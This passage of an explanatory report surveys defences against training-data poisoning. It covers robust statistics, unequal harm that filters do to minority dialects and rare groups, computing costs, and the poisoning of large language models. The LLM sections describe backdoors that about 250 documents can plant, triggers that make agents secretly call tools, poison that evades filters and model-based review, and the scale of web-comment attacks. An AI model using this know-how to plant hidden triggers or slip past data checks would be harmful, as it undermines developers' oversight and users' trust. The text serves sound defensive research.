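The errors in the right-hand column appear to cover only the points Proda kept, so they are weak evidence that a high guess is harmless or even beneficial. For bicycle hire, the reported error is 0.015 on clean data and about $10^{-19}$ after a high guess, and no model predicts bicycle hire that precisely. Discarding the worst-fitting points lowers the error on the rest whether or not the predictions improve. If a defender removes the 20% of clean, normally distributed points with the largest residuals, the mean squared residual of the others falls by 56%. Müller and colleagues' test is therefore better evidence about high guesses. Both studies clearly show that low guesses are dangerous.

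The defender can avoid guessing the poisoning rate when estimating a mean and many similar quantities. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general technique for turning an algorithm requiring a tight limit on the poisoning rate into one that needs no limit and has essentially the same accuracy. Lepski's method is an older approach.

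1. Run the estimator with several assumed rates, and calculate an error margin around each estimate.
2. Start with the highest assumed rate and move down.
3. Stop at the lowest rate whose range still overlaps the range of every higher rate.

Every rate at or above the true one gives a range that contains the true value, so all these ranges overlap. The chosen estimate is therefore off by at most three times the margin the defender would have had with the true rate.

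This gives a good estimate but no reliable statement of how good it is. With 10,000 clean observations of variance 1, the standard 95% confidence interval for the mean is the estimate plus or minus 0.02. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a corresponding interval for data with a known poisoning rate $\epsilon$. It extends on each side of the median by

$$\sqrt{2.1\pi}\left(\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}+\epsilon\right).$$

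For the same 10,000 observations, this is 0.035 if the defender knows the data are clean, and 0.16 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

If the defender knows only that the poisoning rate is at most 5%, Luo and Gao prove that even on clean data no valid confidence interval can shrink faster than the order of $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving the width of a standard interval takes four times as much data. When the interval shrinks this slowly, halving it takes $n^4$ observations instead of $n$, or $10^{16}$ instead of 10,000. The interval must stay wide because a clean sample centred on zero looks much like a poisoned sample in which the honest points have a slightly different mean and the poisoned points fill the gaps. Only the far tails can rule this out, and even a large sample has few points there.

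Luo and Gao also construct an interval that reaches this rate, but with 10,000 clean observations their formula gives a margin of about 0.62. A defender would do better to assume 5% throughout and accept the margin of 0.16, although this margin stays above about 0.13 however much data there is.

The problem remains when the attacker is weaker. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, consider an attacker who can shift the values behind some observations but cannot control the measurement noise. If the poisoning rate and the size of the noise are both unknown, the length of a valid interval is at least of order $n^{-1/8}$, so halving that length takes 256 times as much data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the same question in many dimensions, where confidence sets are again straightforward to construct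 if the defender knows the poisoning rate.

### Whose examples the filter removes

The overall false positive rate can be low even when a filter removes much of one group's data. Suppose 1% of the million documents are in a minority dialect, and the filter wrongly removes 5,000 of these 10,000 documents but only 0.5% of the other good ones. The overall false positive rate is still only about 1%. The loss would barely change average test accuracy, because the dialect makes up only 1% of the test set too.

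Rare examples are at particular risk because most filters score an example by how much it differs from the rest or how badly the model fits it. They can also be the only evidence about their kind. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studies long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. In simplified form, he shows that a model's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least

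$$\tau_1 \times (\text{number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong}),$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training data. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training examples are the only ones of their kind, and each of these kinds makes up about one in 10,000 future inputs. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of the data could remove all 500. If the model can't work out their labels from other examples, its error rises by about five percentage points, and the whole increase falls on rare inputs.

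The same thing can happen when the defender keeps every example but limits its influence. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained models with clipped, noisy gradients. Accuracy fell much more for under-represented classes and groups than for others. In a model that classified faces by gender, this training widened an existing accuracy gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned faces. Clipping shortens the long gradients of rare examples, and a small group has few gradients to outweigh the noise. Most of the robust rules for combining gradients also lost accuracy in the federated tests with rare digits, even without an attack.

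In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of filtering on C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models. C4's makers had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. This rule removed about 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those it linked to Hispanic speakers, compared with 6% for White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

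More recently, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined a filter that uses an existing model to select web images with matching captions. It excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than other data. Both filters were meant to remove low-quality or offensive content, not poison, so these figures do not predict what a poisoning filter would remove. But they show that a rule can affect groups very unequally without mentioning any of them.

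### Can the defender reduce this harm?

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, so that the filter removes the same share of good examples from all of them. In the dialect example, the filter would then remove 1% of the dialect's good documents instead of half. But an attacker could write the poison in the dialect. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width and the original filter caught 90% of the poison, the new threshold for the dialect would catch only about 15%. Of 250 poisoned documents, about 213 would get through instead of 25. The filter also has to recognise the dialect, and an attacker may be able to imitate the features it uses to do so.

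A defender can give the remaining examples from a small group more weight to make up for those the filter removed, but this also increases the influence of any poison in that group. If each example counts ten times, an attacker who adds 50 examples to the group gains the influence of 500 ordinary ones. Reducing the weight of suspicious examples instead of removing them keeps some information about rare groups, but also some of the poison.

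A person could check the roughly 10,200 documents the filter removed and restore the good ones, which would take 170 hours at one minute each. This works well if the poison is obvious to a reader. But if readers missed 86% of the poisoned documents, as professional annotators did with subtly altered images, they would restore about 194 of the 225 that the filter caught.

Verified examples from each group can help more directly, as balanced classes did for SAGE, because they give the filter evidence of what unusual but legitimate examples look like. But the defender must know which groups to include, and Han and colleagues note that the work of careful inspection grows in proportion to the number of examples verified.

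### Computing costs

The extra computation ranges from a sort to thousands of training runs.

| Defence | Main extra work | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | Sort the values in each coordinate | No extra training |
| Filtering along the direction of greatest variance | Several passes over the data | Each pass grows with points × dimensions |
| Krum | Compare every pair of machines | 300 pairs for 25 machines, about 500,000 for 1,000 |
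| TRIM and iTrim | Refit the model repeatedly | Up to 20 fits for TRIM and 120 for iTrim in Müller and colleagues' tests |
| BayesClean | Decompose the table of features | Grows with $nd^2$ when points outnumber features |
| Sever | Retrain after each round of filtering, and compute a gradient for every example | One extra training run per round |
| Private training | Clip every example's gradient separately at every step | Applies to the whole training run |
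| Partition aggregation | Train many small models and run all of them for every prediction | 15 to thousands of models |
| Bagging and randomised smoothing | Train many models on random versions of the data | Often hundreds or thousands of models |

For regression, these costs are usually small. Müller and colleagues report that iTrim took an average of 1.6 minutes per dataset on six processor cores. Proda is an exception, because at least one of its random groups must contain no poison. If each group has $\gamma$ points, the poisoning rate is $\alpha$ and the defender accepts a failure probability of $p$, the number of groups it must draw is

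$$\frac{\log p}{\log\left(1-(1-\alpha)^{\gamma}\right)}.$$

With $p=10^{-5}$ and groups of 50, this is about 2,200 groups at an assumed poisoning rate of 10% and 807,000 at 20%. A cautiously high estimate of the rate can therefore increase computing time as well as the amount of data lost. The researchers tested the defence with only three to eight features per dataset because of computational limits.

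Partition aggregation takes less computation to train than the number of models suggests, because each model sees only a small part of the data. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity it used on CIFAR-10. Training and running 500 models instead of 15 took over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of just over 10%, while accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50%. The amount of poison had no clear effect on energy use. They compared only these two settings and give no energy figure for an undefended model, so the total energy the defence adds remains unknown. They also warn that an attacker might recognise a defence from its pattern of energy use.

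Computation at prediction time can matter more than computation during training, because a company trains a model occasionally but may use it millions of times a day. A defence that takes a vote among 500 models has to run all 500 for every input. Filters and robust regression add no computation at prediction time because they produce a single ordinary model.

### Which costs are unavoidable?

Some loss of precision is unavoidable on normal data, because no estimator that limits the influence of each point can match the mean. Frank Hampel proved in the 1960s that, for any given limit on this influence, Huber's estimator has the smallest variance. The defender can make the loss as small as desired, but only by allowing each point more influence. Luo and Gao also proved their result on confidence intervals, so better algorithms cannot remove the loss it describes. That loss affects the intervals,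 but the estimate itself can be nearly as accurate as if the defender had known the poisoning rate.

Some of the harm to small groups follows from the definition of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record, true or false, can change the model. Suppose that a model trained with differential privacy at $\gamma=0.1$ has a 1% chance of recognising a patient's rare condition without that patient's record. With the record, the chance is at most 1.1%. With 50 such records, the limit is too loose to prevent the model from recognising the condition, so the unavoidable harm falls on the rarest cases.

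Wang and colleagues' Lethal Dose Conjecture implies a related conflict, though nobody has proved the conjecture in general. Under the conjecture, a model tolerates less poison on inputs that take more examples to learn. If a kind of input makes up one in 1,000 examples, a learner may need about 1,000 examples before it sees even one. The model would then tolerate only about a tenth as much poison on that kind as on inputs it can learn from 100 examples.

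No comparable proof covers most of the other losses. Particular filters' false positive rates, the accuracy that partition aggregation loses on clean images and the amount of computation depend on current methods. Anderson and Phillips reduced one such loss by correcting a threshold, and partition aggregation would lose less accuracy with models that learn from fewer examples. Unequal removal rates, such as those in C4, also depend on the filter's design. But if a small group's honest examples look the same as poison to every available test, a filter must keep or remove both, and separating them requires information from outside the dataset.

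## Do these defences work for large language models?

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Developers train them in stages. In pretraining, they learn from a huge collection of text, mostly from the open web. In fine-tuning, they learn from a much smaller set of example requests and answers, and in preference training, from people's choices between pairs of answers. An attacker could poison the data at any stage, for example by adding text to web pages, writing malicious examples while working for a contractor, or misreporting preferences.

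Most of the experiments described so far poisoned around 1% or more of the training data. The largest model in a 2025 poisoning experiment was pretrained on 260 billion tokens, so poisoning 1% would take 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length used in that experiment. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

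### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran that experiment and found no such protection. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation, so the larger models also trained on more clean text. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained three models for each setting, 72 in all.

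The backdoor they tested was harmless. After a trigger phrase, the model should produce gibberish, and otherwise it should write normally. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. If the model gives the $T$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

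A text in which every token had a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 at every model size. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 20-fold difference in the poisoning rate had almost no effect on the result.

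Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. More were required when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because it takes a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. In fine-tuning tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

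Ordinary tests would not have revealed these backdoors. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

The number 250 is specific to this backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that more complicated behaviour might take more examples, and *SilentCall* (2026) supports this. It studies backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a software tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Fewer than 750 failed even in a dataset where 750 would have made up 49% of the total, and adding clean data did not protect the model against larger numbers of poisoned examples.

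### How far clean training weakens a backdoor

The training developers do after pretraining can weaken what a model learned from poison. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. How quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been arranged in the earlier batches, but they tried only three arrangements and drew no general rule. In a fine-tuning test on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones almost eliminated the backdoor.

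Examples that contradict the backdoor weaken it much faster. When the researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure almost eliminated it in Pythia. This case favours the defender, because the researchers knew the hidden behaviour and chose the examples accordingly. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. A 2024 study found that backdoors producing gibberish survived later training but most backdoors for answering harmful requests did not. Another found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models.

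Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite relationship with size for a different kind of poison. They pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the poison had no trigger, so the result does not settle what happens to backdoors in large models.

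### Why the number can matter more than the share

A toy model suggests one explanation for the constant number. Suppose one parameter, $u$, affects the output only when the trigger is present. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so their gradients leave $u$ alone. If $u$ starts at 0 and each poisoned document moves it 1% of the remaining way towards the attacker's target of 1, then after $N$ poisoned documents

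$$u = 1-0.99^{N}.$$

This is 63% of the way after 100 poisoned documents, 92% after 250 and 99% after 500, however much clean text the model reads in between. If another parameter, $w$, affects ordinary text, every clean document pulls it towards 0 and every poisoned one pulls it towards 1 with equal force, so it settles near the average, which is the poisoning rate $\epsilon$. More clean data therefore dilutes the effect on $w$ but not on $u$. Real networks do not separate their parameters so neatly, which may be why clean training still weakens a backdoor.

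Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) examine damage of the second kind in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They poisoned a larger share of the training text and measured $\Delta$, the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. The damage depended on the poisoned share $\epsilon$, roughly following a power law, $\Delta\approx C\epsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training.

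This is surprising because, as they show, the exponent should be 2 in a smooth model, so halving the poisoning rate should cut the damage to a quarter. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss rises only with the square of that distance.

A fractional exponent can arise when rare, extreme examples carry useful information. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out poison but loses some of that information, and the best compromise shifts with the poisoning rate. Halder and colleagues solve such a regression problem exactly. The exponent depends on a number $q$ that describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. It is $q/(q+2)$ if the number of features grows in step with the number of examples, and $2-2/q$ if data are plentiful.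 For $q=3$ these are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold cut in the poisoning rate reduces the damage 4-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second. They only hypothesise that this problem is linked to real language models.

The share of poisoned examples can also matter in fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a fine-tuning poison that survived all eleven data-level defences they tried, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and review by a language model that knew how the attack worked. The poison's effect depended on its share of the dataset, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 changed the model about as much as 4,000 out of 10,000.

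The training stage cannot explain the difference from Souly and colleagues' result, because they and *SilentCall* both found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning too. A more likely explanation is the kind of behaviour the poison taught. In this test the poison shifted the model's general preferences, with no trigger, so clean examples could counteract it on ordinary requests, as they do for $w$. This remains a guess, because the comparison of shares covered only one model and one target, and most of the other experiments used training sets made up entirely of poison. A direct test would put both kinds of poison into the same model and vary only the amount of clean data.

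### Why guarantees stated as a share say little

The guarantees from robust statistics hold against a backdoor that needs 250 documents, but they protect averages, which a backdoor does not need to move. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, an attacker can barely move an average anyway. The filter for robust means would also have almost nothing to detect, because the poison would have to lie about 790 standard deviations out to double the variance in one direction.

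Certificates based on the number of poisoned examples use the right measure but are impractical at this scale. To cover 250 inserted documents, partition aggregation needs a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models that give the same answer. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each would learn from 520 million, less than a twentieth of the text that Souly and colleagues' smallest model normally received. The guarantee from differential privacy is also too weak to help. Even with $\gamma=0.1$, a strict setting, it allows 250 records to multiply the probability of a bad result by up to $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion.

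### Checking where the data came from

Because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough, it helps to keep an attacker's text out of the collection. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets whose publishers distribute only a list of web addresses with captions or labels. Each developer downloads the images later, by which time somebody else may control the address. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed addresses and controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

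A cryptographic hash prevents this substitution. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The publisher computes the hash of each image when listing it, and the downloader discards any image whose hash no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets came with hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

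Checking hashes fully protects against substituted files, but it also removes a lot of clean data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or cropping. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can alter an image until its perceptual hash matches. Neither kind of hash protects against a file that was already poisoned when the publisher listed it.

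Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but a dataset copied before they do so preserves it. Carlini and colleagues recommend that Wikipedia hold each copy back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take about 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, the copy would then include only about a tenth of malicious edits. Both methods work less well for articles and languages with few active editors.

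Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, the huge public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many pretraining collections. It has no trusted original to compare against and no editors, and legitimate pages change all the time. For such archives, the researchers suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many separate sites, which would make an attack harder but would not stop a determined attacker.

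Official guidance similarly emphasises where training data comes from. NIST's 2025 taxonomy recommends that publishers of web datasets supply hashes and that developers check them. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint advice on AI data security that recommends tracking the source of training data and using hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate for filters.

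### What text filters remove

Developers of language models already discard most of the web text they collect, mainly to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues measured how much poison this filtering removes, using Dolma 3, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with public filters. They considered an attacker who can only post comments on other people's pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the filters on those copies.

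| Stage | Share that passes (%) |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1 |

Each percentage is a share of the pages that passed the previous stage. The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages with a captured comment, and all the stages together let through about 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 documents into the final collection, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

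The filters rejected poisoned and ordinary pages at almost the same rate. They passed 5.5% of poisoned pages and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because deduplication compares whole pages, and the same comment can appear on many different pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed conspicuous poison, such as strings meant to trigger gibberish, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims kept their meaning.

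Perplexity filters have a similar weakness, because they can miss a few poisoned words in a long document. They discard documents whose text an existing language model predicts very poorly. Suppose the model gives each ordinary token a probability of one in 10 and each random token a probability of one in 100,000. If half of a 1,000-token document is random, its perplexity is 1,000, far above the 10 of ordinary text. But if only 10 tokens are random, the perplexity is just 11. A filter could score short passages instead of whole documents, but legitimate web text also contains many passages that are hard to predict, such as computer code, tables and misspelt names. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish fluent false statements from fluent true ones.

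General detectors of unusual text have not solved the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three of them on a fine-tuning dataset with about 2% poison. The researchers applied each detector to the requests, the answers and both together, and set it to flag the most unusual 2%. Most of these combinations found no poisoned examples, even though the defender knew the poisoning rate.

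*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better figures for a filter designed for captioned images. The filter found an average of 98.4% of the poison in 19 datasets and never less than 90%, with an average false positive rate of 5.4%. Three rival filters found 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. Captions give a filter extra evidence because it can check whether they match the images. The false positive rate is still high for pretraining data, where poison is so rare that nearly everything the filter removed would be clean.

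A language model can also read the training data and flag suspicious examples. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that this stops standard attacks, whose examples contain openly suspicious text, but it failed against their own attack even when the model was given a full description of it. They recommend also auditing the trained model. Their audits sometimes detected a problem, but did worse when the poisoned behaviour needed a trigger. The computation required also limits this kind of data review. Processing a text takes a model roughly a third of the computation that learning from it does, so reviewing a whole pretraining collection with a model of the same size would add about a third to the computation used for training. This matters much less for fine-tuning datasets because they are small.

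### Checking answers against known facts

If false claims get through the filters, a developer can still look for them in the model's answers. Alber and colleagues tested this on medical text in 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made 0.001% of a model's training data medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, says that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models also failed to detect the poisoning.

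One defence compares the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. If an answer claims a link that the graph does not contain, the system flags it. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About four fifths of the flagged passages were harmful. That share would fall if harmful passages were rarer in everyday use than in the simulation.

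This check does not depend on how the error arose, so it also catches mistakes unrelated to poisoning. But it works only where a reliable graph exists. A treatment too new to be in the graph would look like misinformation, and a graph of medical facts does not protect against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

### Learning from corrupted preferences

In preference training, the poison can be as small as a reversed choice. People compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, the loss for one comparison is

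$$\ell(m)=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),$$

where the margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. A larger margin means a lower loss. An attacker who reverses the choice makes the model increase the margin in the wrong direction.

If people make random mistakes at a known rate $\epsilon$, the defender can correct for them exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

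$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(m)=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)-\epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

A label is correct with probability $1-\epsilon$, contributing $\ell_{\text{robust}}(m)$, and reversed with probability $\epsilon$, contributing $\ell_{\text{robust}}(-m)$. Averaging these cancels the $\ell(-m)$ terms and leaves exactly $\ell(m)$, the loss that clean labels would have given. The denominator is zero at $\epsilon=0.5$, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. According to the book, most real error rates are between 5% and 20%.

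An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, so the errors need not be random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons concern one topic, and the attacker reverses 60 of them. The overall error rate is 6%, but only 40% of the labels on that topic are correct. Without the correction, a model free to fit each topic separately would learn to prefer the right answer on that topic with a probability of 40%. With the correction set to 6%, the probability becomes $(0.40-0.06)/(1-0.12)$, or about 39%. The formula assumes that most labels on each topic are correct, so it moves the model slightly further towards the attacker's labels.

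Distributionally robust optimisation, a second family of methods, makes no assumption about how errors arise. It trains the model to do well on the worst set of preferences within some distance of the observed ones. The defender must choose this distance, and a large one can keep the model from learning much from honest preferences. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) proposes a version that withstood noisy labels better than ordinary DPO and earlier methods of this family, both on a standard preference dataset and on public health tasks. Its tests concern noise, so they are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who concentrates on one topic.

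Earlier robust methods mostly deal with random noise or shifts in the data, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes two methods for labels reversed deliberately. One removes the $K$ comparisons that most affect training and learns from the rest, much as TRIM discards the points with the largest residuals. The other keeps every comparison but smoothly lowers the weight of those with a high impact. If the attacker's 60 reversals are among the most influential comparisons, removing them leaves 40 correct labels on the topic and no false ones. But the defender has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are false, and the only honest comparisons on a rare topic may also have a high impact.
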